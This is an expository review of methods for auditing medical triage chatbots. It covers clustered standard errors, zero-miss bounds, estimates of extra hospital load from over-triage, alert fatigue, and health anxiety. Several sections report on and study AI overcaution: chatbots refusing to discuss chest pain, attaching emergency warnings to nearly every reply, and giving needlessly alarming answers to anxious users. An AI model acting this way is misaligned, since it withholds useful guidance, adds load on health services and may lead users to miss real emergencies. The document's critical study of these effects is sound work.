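All these rates come from a sample of cases, and the sample is often smaller than it looks. Suppose an audit has ten emergency scenarios and makes 16 variants of each by changing details such as the patient's race. A chatbot misses every variant of two scenarios and gets every variant of the other eight right. It misses 32 of 160 emergencies, or 20%.

The 160 replies cover only ten emergencies, each presented in 16 variants. Once we know the answer to one variant, we learn nothing new from the other 15, so the margin of error is about 25 percentage points, not the roughly 6 it would be if the replies were independent. The emergency rate for ChatGPT Health has the same problem to a greater degree, because its 64 replies come from two scenarios.

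Answers to variants usually resemble each other without being identical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error, the basis of the margin of error, that covers anything in between:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of replies, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different replies to the same scenario, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts every such pair in both orders. If the chatbot tends to get all variants of a scenario right or all wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the ordinary formula is enough. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the result.

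The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models answered 50 vignettes three times each, producing 900 replies. Accuracy was 89.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 83.0% to 94.4%. The interval would have been about 87% to 91% for 900 independent cases. The published interval is as wide as one from roughly 115 independent cases.

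The psychiatric study had the same problem with missed emergencies. All 23 misses came from nine vignettes, and two of those, a severe panic disorder and a delirium in a patient with dementia, accounted for 12. The researchers allowed for this clustering and gave a 95% interval of 1.8% to 15.9% for the under-triage rate. Treating the 415 trials as independent would have given an interval of about 3% to 8%.

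Repeating a question reduces only the error that comes from a chatbot varying its answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question six times instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by 56%. More repeats can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The gain may be smaller for triage. When the psychiatric team sent each message three times to each of 13 chatbots, all three answers matched 91% of the time, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy only from 50.6% to 51.7%.

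Comparing two chatbots is easier if both answer the same cases. The auditor can subtract one chatbot's score from the other's on each case and calculate the standard error of the differences. Cases that are hard for one chatbot are often hard for the other, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. The auditor still has to treat variants of one scenario as a group.

### What zero misses can prove

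Some chatbots miss no emergencies in testing, but their true miss rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so any rate much higher than that would probably have produced at least one miss. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule for surgical complications that have not happened yet, provided that there are more than 30 cases.

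| Independent emergencies, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Seven of the fifteen chatbots in the psychiatric study missed none of their 28 emergencies. With so few cases, each one's true miss rate could still be as high as 12.3%, according to the study's exact calculation. At that rate, System A would miss about 25 of its 200 emergencies.

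The rule also fails if the cases are not independent. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct replies to textbook emergencies covered only four conditions. If the replies were independent, they would suggest a miss rate below about 2.3%, but four independent emergencies without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 53%.

Small errors in measuring the false-alarm rate matter too, because the rate applies to so many people. If an audit had measured System A's 28% on 100 independent non-emergencies, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. System A could then be sending between about 1,900 and 3,600 of the 9,800 users without an emergency to hospital unnecessarily.

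## Estimating the extra load on health services

An unnecessary referral adds to the load on a hospital only if the user acts on it. Among 10,000 users, System A wrongly sends 1,764 more people to emergency care than System B, but some of them will ignore the advice and others were going to hospital anyway. The extra load is:

extra visits = people wrongly sent × share who go × share of those who would not have gone anyway − visits averted elsewhere

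If half of the 1,764 go, and 70% of those would otherwise have stayed away, there would be 1,764 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 617, extra visits before subtracting any averted visits. Both shares are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Share who go | 30% would not have gone anyway | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 88 | 123 |
| 25% | 132 | 221 | 309 |
| 50% | 265 | 441 | 617 |
| 70% | 370 | 617 | 864 |

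The second share has to be measured among the people who go to hospital, not everyone who gets the advice, because people who already planned to go are the most likely to follow it. If 30% of the 1,764 had planned to go and 90% of them go, they account for 476 of the 882 visits. That leaves 406 extra visits instead of 617.

### Adding the visits a tool prevents

The last term in the formula covers people whom the tool persuades to stay away from hospital. Suppose System A wrongly sends in everyone that System B does, plus the 1,764 additional users. Neither system sends in the other 7,056 users without an emergency. If 10% of those 7,056 had planned to go to hospital and the milder advice keeps half of them away, it prevents 353 visits.

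System B gives the milder advice to the 1,764 as well. In the first example, 265 of them would have gone to hospital without any tool. If System B also keeps half of these away, it prevents another 132 visits.

| Compared with no tool | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly sent to emergency care | 2,744 | 980 |
| Of these, go to hospital | 1,372 | 490 |
| Of these, would not have gone anyway | 960 | 343 |
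| Visits averted | 353 | 485 |
| Net change in unnecessary visits | +607 | −142 |

With these invented shares, System A adds to the hospital's load and System B reduces it, although most of System B's emergency referrals are false alarms. The gap between the two is about 750 visits, larger than the 617 we started with. An auditor should therefore say whether the comparison is with another tool or with no tool.

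The same calculation works for GP appointments, which matter more for many chatbots because their usual mistake is to send self-care patients to a doctor. If a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people to see a GP, 65% go, and 70% of those would otherwise have stayed at home, the advice adds 455 appointments.

### How many people follow the advice?

The best data come from England's NHS 111 telephone line, because researchers can link its calls to hospital records. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2013 to 2017. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) did the same for patients of all ages in London over nearly the same period.

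| Advice from NHS 111 | Yorkshire and the Humber: went to an emergency department within 48 hours | London: emergency department was the next service used |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an emergency department | 68.6% | 42% |
| Primary or community care | 8.5% | 7% |
| Self-care | 18.2% | 5% |

The London figures are lower at least partly because they count only the first service a patient used after the call. Someone who saw an out-of-hours GP and then went to hospital counts as not having followed the advice. Of the London patients told to go to an emergency department, 34% used no recorded service at all. (The advice itself was missing from the records for two-thirds of the London cases, and the Yorkshire self-care group includes people who hung up before getting any advice.)

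Subtracting the second row from the first gives a rough estimate of how much the advice changes behaviour. In Yorkshire, callers told to go to an emergency department were 60 percentage points more likely to go than those told to use primary care. In London, the difference was 35 points. Applied to the 1,764, these differences would mean about 1,060 extra visits at the Yorkshire rate and 620 at the London rate. Both figures are probably too high, because the callers sent to hospital presumably had more alarming symptoms and more of them would have gone even without calling.

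In Yorkshire, 16.5% of people who followed NHS 111's advice to go to hospital had a non-urgent visit, meaning that they received no test, treatment or referral that required a major emergency department. This definition can undercount unnecessary visits, because even a blood test with a normal result can make a visit count as necessary.

Users of a website may be much less likely to follow its advice than people who have spoken to someone on the telephone. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) studied 116,890 sessions on the Symptomate website between January and August 2025. Users could choose between the usual questionnaire and a chat version in which a language model handled the conversation. The same program produced the triage advice in both.

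| Advice | Planned to follow it, questionnaire | Planned to follow it, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Routine consultation | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| Emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

If 10.5% of the 1,764 went, and 70% of those would not have gone otherwise, there would be 130 extra visits. If 23.7% went, there would be 293. So an equally cautious chatbot could put more load on hospitals than a questionnaire, because more people follow its advice. The same table suggests it could also keep more people at home.

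These numbers are weak evidence, though. They cover only users who answered a voluntary question at the end, 5.9% of questionnaire users and 31.2% of chat users. Users also chose which version to use, and all the researchers work for Infermedica, which makes Symptomate. Most importantly, nobody checked what the users did next.

### Planned care and actual care

The second share in the formula depends on what people would have done without the tool. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked in Axios, "without it, what would you have done?" Researchers usually try to find out by asking users about their plans before they enter any symptoms.

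Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, went further and compared those plans with what people did. Between November 2023 and October 2024, they enrolled 1,470 adults who used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Participants stated their plans before the assessment and again after reading Ada's report. The team then searched CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed those who had none. (Six of the eleven researchers work for Ada, but a CUF team audited the statistics independently.)

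A third of the participants changed their plans right after reading the report. The table shows what happened to the 717 people whose original plan and later behaviour are both known.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Home or pharmacy | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | – |

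Although 96 people had planned to go to an emergency department, 152 went. Of the 96, 37 (38.5%) went elsewhere or stayed at home, and 93 people who had not planned to go did. Cotte and colleagues list reduced emergency visits among the effects in their discussion, but their table shows an increase.

The 56 additional visits also cannot all be attributed to Ada, because the study had no control group and some patients probably got worse during the two weeks. The share of patients planning to seek emergency care rose only from 9.4% to 10.8% immediately after Ada's report, which was not a statistically significant change. This suggests that much of the later increase had other causes. Many of the unplanned visits were also justified. CUF physicians judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, including 54 by people who had not originally planned to go.

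The participants also differed from typical Ada users because they had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which someone planning to stay at home has little reason to do. The team did not learn what 749 of the 1,470 participants went on to do. In the wider group of about 16,000 users, the share planning self-care rose from 13.7% to 16.9% after the assessment.

*Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* also suggests that symptom checkers often make people's plans less urgent. In its much larger data set of more than 150,000 uses of an online triage tool, the planned level of care became less urgent in over a quarter of cases and more urgent in about one in 20. Lay people often overestimate how urgently they need care, so a tool that is too cautious by a clinician's standards can still reduce demand if its users would have been more cautious without it.

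However, all of these users were reporting what they intended to do, which is a poor predictor of actual visits. In the Portuguese study, only 45.4% of people got the type of care they had planned after reading Ada's report.

### What people decide after asking a chatbot

The best experiment on how chatbots affect decisions about care is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults each read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache during a night out at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario.

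The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
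| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. Much of the information the models could provide was lost in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. In one extreme case, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

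Most audits give a chatbot the whole case, so their over-triage rates can't simply go into the first term of the load formula.

Participants in all four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, so these chatbots did not cause a rush to hospital. GPT-4o users chose slightly more urgent care than the control group. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user would have the more urgent choice than a randomly chosen control participant about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if there were no difference. The researchers did not consider the difference statistically significant, but they warn that developers may have an incentive to make chatbots send more people to doctors, and that health services should watch for this.

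The three models are now far behind the best ones, and newer chatbots may explain their advice better or ask more questions. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms such as a headache, and might well have chosen differently if they had really been ill. Replacing them with software would not have helped, because language models playing the patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

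### Surveys of visits that chatbots prevent

In a Gallup survey from late 2025, 14% of recent chatbot users said they had skipped care because of AI advice, but 84% still saw a healthcare provider, according to West Health, Gallup's partner in the survey. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* reports that 11.6% of 2,460 people surveyed had put off or cancelled care because of AI advice. A third of those 2,460 people were students and 29% worked in technology, so they do not represent the general public.

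In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese equate that 14% with 14 million American adults, which may be too high. The survey found that 25% of adults had ever used AI for health information. With roughly 265 million adults in the United States, 14% of that group would be about 9 million people. Gallup may have counted recent users differently, but the article does not explain the difference.

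Even 9 million skipped visits in a month could outweigh the unnecessary visits that chatbots cause. We can't tell, because none of these surveys reports how many people went to a doctor only because a chatbot told them to. The KFF poll counted people who saw a clinician after asking AI, but many of them would have gone anyway. Hutnyan (2026) writes in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use general chatbots for their own care.

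Users may also report avoiding visits without any drop in a health service's total. In a British pilot that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, 18% of people who used an online consultation system had planned to book an appointment but decided not to. But they cite an evaluation of the first year of the NHS 111 telephone line, which found no reduction in emergency calls and no shift of patients from emergency to urgent care. *The place of digital triage in a complex healthcare system* describes the research on whether digital triage reduces demand as equivocal.

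### What an unnecessary visit costs

An unnecessary visit costs money, takes up the patient's time and can delay other people's treatment.

The cost of extra visits depends on who pays for them and how. An insurer may owe a fee for every visit. A hospital with a fixed budget has already paid for its building and the staff on duty, so one more patient adds only the cost of supplies and tests. Suppose, using invented prices, that a visit costs £200 on average, but only £50 of that depends on whether the patient comes. The 617 extra visits then cost £123,400 at the average price and £30,850 at the lower one. The lower figure is better for a small change in demand, but if the extra patients keep coming, the hospital will eventually need more staff and the average becomes more realistic.

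Patients lose time and perhaps wages, pay for travel and, in some countries, pay for the visit itself. Some may have turned to a chatbot to avoid these expenses. In the KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, rising to 32% among those with incomes below $40,000. Some patients do benefit from the visit, for example through reassurance or treatment for an unrelated problem.

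The effect on others in the waiting room depends on how busy the hospital already is. In the simplest textbook model, patients arrive at random and one doctor sees them in turn:

average wait = average treatment time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

If treatment takes 15 minutes and the doctor is busy 70% of the time, patients wait 35 minutes on average. If extra patients raise the busy share to 72%, the wait grows by about four minutes. If the doctor was already busy 90% of the time, a rise to 92% increases the wait from 135 minutes to more than 172. Real emergency departments have many doctors and see the sickest patients first, so these exact figures do not apply to them, but extra patients still add more to waits when the department is already busy. Auditors should therefore ask when the extra patients arrive as well as how many there are.

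The extra load also depends on how many people use the service. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that people completed 661,987 sessions on the NHS 111 website in April 2024. About 21% ended with advice to seek emergency treatment or an ambulance, and 8% with advice to manage the problem at home. If the website wrongly sent one more user in every hundred to an emergency department, and 35% of those became extra visits, as in our first example, England would have about 2,300 more visits a month. That would increase monthly visits by around 0.1%, based on the roughly 25 million visits a year that *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* gives for 2019–2020. The increase would be hard to notice nationally, though a crowded department might notice its share on a Monday evening.

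### Over-triage inside the hospital

Hospitals also over-triage patients who have already arrived, which measurably affects how long they stay. *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. It compares the urgency level each patient received on arrival with the care they later needed.

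| Group | Comparison group | Extra delay before care | Extra time in the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases with too urgent a level | mild cases with the right level | 3 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Serious cases with too mild a level | serious cases with the right level | 8 minutes | not in the published summary |

The delays are small, but the longer stays add up to 70 extra hours in the department for every hundred over-triaged patients with mild problems, compared with similar patients who were triaged correctly. Over-triage is also common. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), which covers the same hospitals and years, found it in 28.9% of visits and under-triage in 3.3%.

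Someone who comes to the hospital only because of a chatbot takes up space for the whole visit. If an average visit lasted three hours, the 617 extra visits would take up about 1,850 hours. Multiplying the 617 visits by the 42 minutes, which gives about 430 hours, would be a mistake because Sax and colleagues compared patients who were all at the hospital already. The extra 42 minutes would apply only to patients whom the hospital then over-triaged as well.

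The study also measured delays only for the misjudged patients, so we cannot use it to estimate how much longer a stroke patient waits because a chatbot has sent in someone with a sore throat.

### Measured links and assumed ones

For a general chatbot, no link in the calculation has a direct measurement from real use.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What an auditor still has to assume |
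|---|---|---|
| People wrongly sent | advice on test cases | that real users describe their symptoms as fully, and how many have an emergency |
| Share who go | visits after NHS 111 calls; stated plans of Symptomate users | that chatbot users behave like either group |
| Share who would not have gone anyway | plans before using a symptom checker | that people would have kept to those plans |
| Visits averted | users' own reports in surveys | that the visits would really have happened |
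| Delay to other patients | delays to patients whom hospitals had misjudged | almost everything |

The share of people who go could plausibly range from 10.5%, as in the Symptomate questionnaire, to 68.6%, as in Yorkshire. If between 30% and 90% of them would not otherwise have gone, System A causes between 56 and 1,089 more visits than System B, before any adjustment for averted visits. An audit should publish a range like this, not just a single figure such as 617.

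A randomised trial could replace most of these assumptions. The developer would randomly assign users to a more cautious or a less cautious version of the chatbot and, with their consent, count their hospital visits over the next two weeks. The difference in visits between the groups would reflect who followed the advice, who would have gone anyway and who stayed at home.

Such a trial could be small if the effect were as large as in our example, where System A adds about six visits per 100 users. If 5% of people using the less cautious system went to hospital and 11% of those using System A did, about 320 people in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 31,000 people per group. That is still feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, although linking their accounts to medical records would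 be difficult.

Where a trial is impossible, researchers can compare health services that adopt a tool with others that don't. Wu, Bao and Sharda (2026), in *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays*, did this for software that drafts clinicians' replies to patients' messages. They compared 267 American hospitals that adopted it in 2023 with 747 that did not, and estimate that the software reduced visits by 12.5%. This is weak evidence about chatbots used at home, because the software is not a triage chatbot and clinicians are still involved in the replies. But the same method could work for a chatbot that some regions or insurers introduce before others.

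## Measuring harm to users: missed urgency, anxiety and disengagement

Overcautious advice can harm the person who receives it as well as the hospital that has to see them. It can cause worry and, less obviously, make someone miss an emergency. The risk of a missed emergency weakens the usual defence that a cautious chatbot at least errs on the safe side.

### How caution can hide an emergency

When a chatbot refuses to discuss a user's chest pain, the user still doesn't know whether to call an ambulance. They may even feel reassured, assuming the chatbot would have told them to call one if the pain were dangerous. An audit's refusal rate in emergencies shows how often this could happen, but not what people do next. To find out, researchers could give people an emergency scenario, randomly show them a refusal, a deferral or no reply, and ask where they would seek care. Refusals are unhelpful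 if people who saw one chose emergency care as often as those who saw no reply, and misleading if they chose it less often.

A chatbot can also answer every question but attach the same emergency warning to almost every reply. Suppose 2% of users have an emergency, and the warning appears in 98% of replies to them and in 90% of replies to everyone else. A user who sees the warning then has a 2.2% chance of having an emergency, so the warning adds almost no information.

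A warning such as "Call 911 if you also have chest pain" can still help a dizzy person who has chest pain, but it leaves the user to do the triage. When Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT about dizziness, it listed twelve accompanying signs that should prompt a 911 call, as well as "new/severe" dizziness, which could describe almost anyone who has just become dizzy. They cite a national survey in which only 12% of American adults had proficient health literacy, the top level, and 36% had basic skills or less.

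An auditor can measure overuse of emergency warnings by counting how often they appear at each triage level. A better test would be to ask readers how urgent a case seems before and after they see the chatbot's reply. If the replies don't help them tell emergencies from mild cases, the warnings give them no usable information, even if each one is accurate.

Repeated false alarms could harm users by gradually teaching them to ignore true ones. To show this, researchers would have to vary the number of false alarms people receive, then give everyone the same true warning and compare their responses. Asking people whether they are tired of warnings is not enough. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from the alerts in the hospital's records system because staff had stopped relying on them.

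### False alarms in hospitals

Most of the evidence on repeated false alarms comes from hospital staff. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013. They timed how long a nurse took to check on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, and counted how many of that patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care needed any action, and 1.0% of those on the general ward.

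| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw figures for the ward show a less consistent pattern. The median response there was slightly faster after 80 or more needless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The slowdown appeared in the longer response times, with a quarter of all responses on the ward taking almost an hour or longer after 80 or more needless alarms. The researchers also had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, so some nurses may have been slow because they were busy.

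A much larger study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), suggests that staff keep responding to the alarms that matter most. It analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and it took an extra 128 alarms per hour to slow them by one second. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and fewer than five extra alarms per hour had the same effect. The monitors used a different sound for each level of severity, which probably helped. A chatbot that gives every symptom the same warning doesn't give users this cue to severity.

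*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue, using computer reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and 2013. One explanation is overload, where too many alerts arrive at once for people to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before.

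The results mostly supported the overload explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But when the clinic introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

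If chatbot users behave like these clinicians, a dozen warnings in one reply may be a bigger problem than one warning in each of a dozen conversations. Developers could test this quite easily by reducing the number of warnings in each reply.

### Do chatbot users respond like nurses?

The hospital results apply only partly to chatbots. A nurse in one of the busier Swedish departments heard an alarm every few minutes, whereas most people probably ask a chatbot about symptoms only occasionally. The nurse also didn't ask for the alarm and isn't the one in danger, while someone who asks about their own chest pain has good reason to read the answer. The results apply more closely to people who often ask about the same complaint, such as recurring palpitations, and get a warning every time.

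Tornado warnings are a better comparison in some ways, because they go to ordinary people who are themselves at risk. About three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) asked people within a month of a warning what they had done, and found that the local false-alarm rate predicted whether they had taken protective action. It also cites an analysis by Simmons and Sutter in which high false-alarm rates raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between local false-alarm rates and protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

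In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. That makes it harder to explain Trainor's result as people learning from experience, and other differences between places may have contributed. Chatbot users may find false alarms even harder to notice. A user who goes to hospital and comes home with a prescription may never learn that the visit was unnecessary.

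The closest medical parallel is a patient who sees a doctor about a possible sign of cancer and learns that it is harmless. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of what such patients did when symptoms later appeared or returned. Some put off seeking help because the earlier result had reassured them, others because they had felt dismissed and didn't want to look like hypochondriacs. In one study, half of 155 people with head and neck cancer who had initially received an all-clear waited more than three weeks before going back. Patients interviewed for *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* gave similar reasons for delays months or even years later.

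A chatbot that sends someone to a doctor with a harmless complaint could have the same effect. After feeling foolish in the surgery, the patient might ignore the chatbot's next warning, even without distrusting it. The evidence for this is weak, though. Fourteen of the 19 studies were purely qualitative, most were retrospective, and in many, researchers interviewed only people who turned out to have cancer. Such studies leave out anyone whose first false alarm made them quicker to seek help the next time.

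False alarms may well lead some chatbot users to ignore true ones, but nobody has shown that they do. The hospital evidence is strongest for people who receive many alarms in a short time, which few chatbot users do.

### Health anxiety among people who check their symptoms

People who use symptom checkers are more anxious about their health than people who don't. *Only the anxious ones?* (Wetzel, Klemmt and colleagues, 2024) surveyed German adults between November 2020 and June 2021 and compared 67 users with 67 non-users of similar age and education. On a standard questionnaire, 52% of the users scored above the cut-off for clinically relevant health anxiety, compared with 12% of the non-users. The survey can't show whether the apps made people anxious or anxious people sought out the apps. The users also rated their health as worse, so some may have had more to worry about.

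An experiment gives better evidence that checking symptoms can cause anxiety. In *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, 147 people, nearly all students, breathed rapidly until they had symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned them to search Google for the cause, use a medical app or wait. Both the Google and app groups ended up more anxious about their health than those who waited, and felt more strongly that they needed a doctor. This extra worry was needless, because the breathing exercise had caused the symptoms.

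A trial with real patients found no such effect. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) studied 363 people who had walked into two emergency departments and an emergency practice in Berlin with less urgent complaints. Half were randomly assigned to use Ada before seeing the doctor. Their anxiety, self-rated from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly from that of the other patients. But these people had already decided to seek care and were about to get it, so advice to see a doctor could hardly alarm them. The same advice might affect someone alone at home at night differently.

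Opposite effects on different users can also cancel out in a trial's average. Wetzel and colleagues cite a study in which some people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while some with low anxiety felt better. Researchers should therefore measure health anxiety at the start of a trial and report the results separately for anxious users.

None of these studies varied how cautious the advice was, so they can show that looking up symptoms makes some people anxious, but not whether a calmer answer would have made them less anxious. For some people, a calm answer may even help keep the anxiety going. Psychologists who study health anxiety describe a cycle in which reassurance brings brief relief but strengthens the belief that the check was necessary, so the person soon checks again.

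*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) gives a first-person account of this. Pan, who has panic disorder, recorded 43 episodes between July 2023 and June 2026 and used ChatGPT in 31 of them. Some explanations made familiar sensations less frightening, but other replies prompted more checking. Pan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should give a user a clear point at which to stop checking. The records cover only one person, and Pan alone coded them, but they follow the same user for far longer than any experiment has. They also show why the problem is hard, since a panic attack can feel like a heart attack and a chatbot can't safely assume that it isn't one.

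### The argument of Guo and colleagues

The position paper *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case against caution. It argues that overcautious health answers are unethical and dangerous for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted fears can drive a person to check or clean repeatedly. A chatbot that dwells on remote risks may feed those fears. The user might then clean until their skin is damaged, have unnecessary tests, or avoid a clinic for fear of infection. The paper also objects that a company which uses caution to protect itself from liability treats vulnerable users as a means to its own ends.

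They reply to several objections. One is that people with OCD shouldn't use chatbots for reassurance. They agree, but point out that many do so anyway and that many don't know they have the disorder. Another is that caution prevents more serious harm across the population. They answer that a chatbot can often recognise anxiety from how a question is phrased, and can then respond more calmly without becoming less safe for others.

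This last reply is the weakest part of the argument, because an anxious person can also have a heart attack, and a chatbot that discounts symptoms because the person sounds anxious could miss it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that models with limited ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones may need to be cautious for now. The approach they want depends on models getting better at making that distinction as well as using a calmer tone.

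Their data come from a small demonstration. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, wrote 21 questions based on their own past, present or hypothetical worries. They put these to the web versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-235B between 11 and 20 August 2025. One of the two tagged the replies without seeing which model had written them, and a second rater independently tagged ten.

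| Tag | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested an unnecessary medical visit | 11 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 1.00 |
| Emphasised the worst case | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 0.74 |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 13 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 0.62 |
| Advised watching for symptoms | 5 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 0.09 |
| Reinforced "what if" thinking | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 0.00 |

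Average kappa across the tags was only 0.53. For the two tags closest to the suspected mechanism of harm, watching for symptoms and "what if" thinking, raters agreed almost no more than chance would predict. Even the perfect score in the first row means little, because only one of the ten replies had that tag.

The difference between Gemini and the other two models is still large enough to take seriously. One question came from someone whose doctors had assessed their chest pain as harmless more than 20 times and had advised them to stop seeking reassurance. Gemini gave a generic suggestion to see a provider if worried. GPT-5 advised against going to the emergency department, offered help with managing anxiety and suggested long-term care from a cardiologist and a therapist. Its answer also covered what to do if the symptoms became severe or changed.

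Guo and colleagues show that some chatbots gave needlessly cautious answers to anxious questions in August 2025. Their central claim, that such answers harm people, rests on clinical reasoning about OCD. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether the answers cause harm, because no user read them and nobody measured anxiety. The questions also came only from people with experience of OCD, and none of them tested whether a model was too relaxed about a real danger.

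### Do cautious answers drive users away?

A user who finds a chatbot too cautious might abandon the conversation, stop trusting the chatbot, turn to a worse source of information or give up on getting care. There is very little direct evidence that any of these happen.

Developers could count abandoned conversations in their logs, but the counts would be hard to interpret. In Pan's records, some conversations ended while the symptoms or the checking continued. A user may stop typing because the answer was useless, because it was sufficient, or because they have left for the hospital. Logs alone don't show which reason applies, so researchers would have to contact a sample of users and ask what happened.

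The closest evidence on trust comes from a study of warnings about chatbots. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either an ordinary disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using language models. The cards reduced trust in the models for health information by almost half a standard deviation, and cards about health risks reduced it more than general ones. They also changed how people weighed chatbots against web search for medical questions. But people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

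These cards warned about AI mistakes rather than illness, so they resemble a disclaimer more than over-triage. The study also measured attitudes, not what people did afterwards. But it suggests that a general warning can make people trust a chatbot less without helping them decide which answers to trust. Users who then turn to web search could get better or worse advice.

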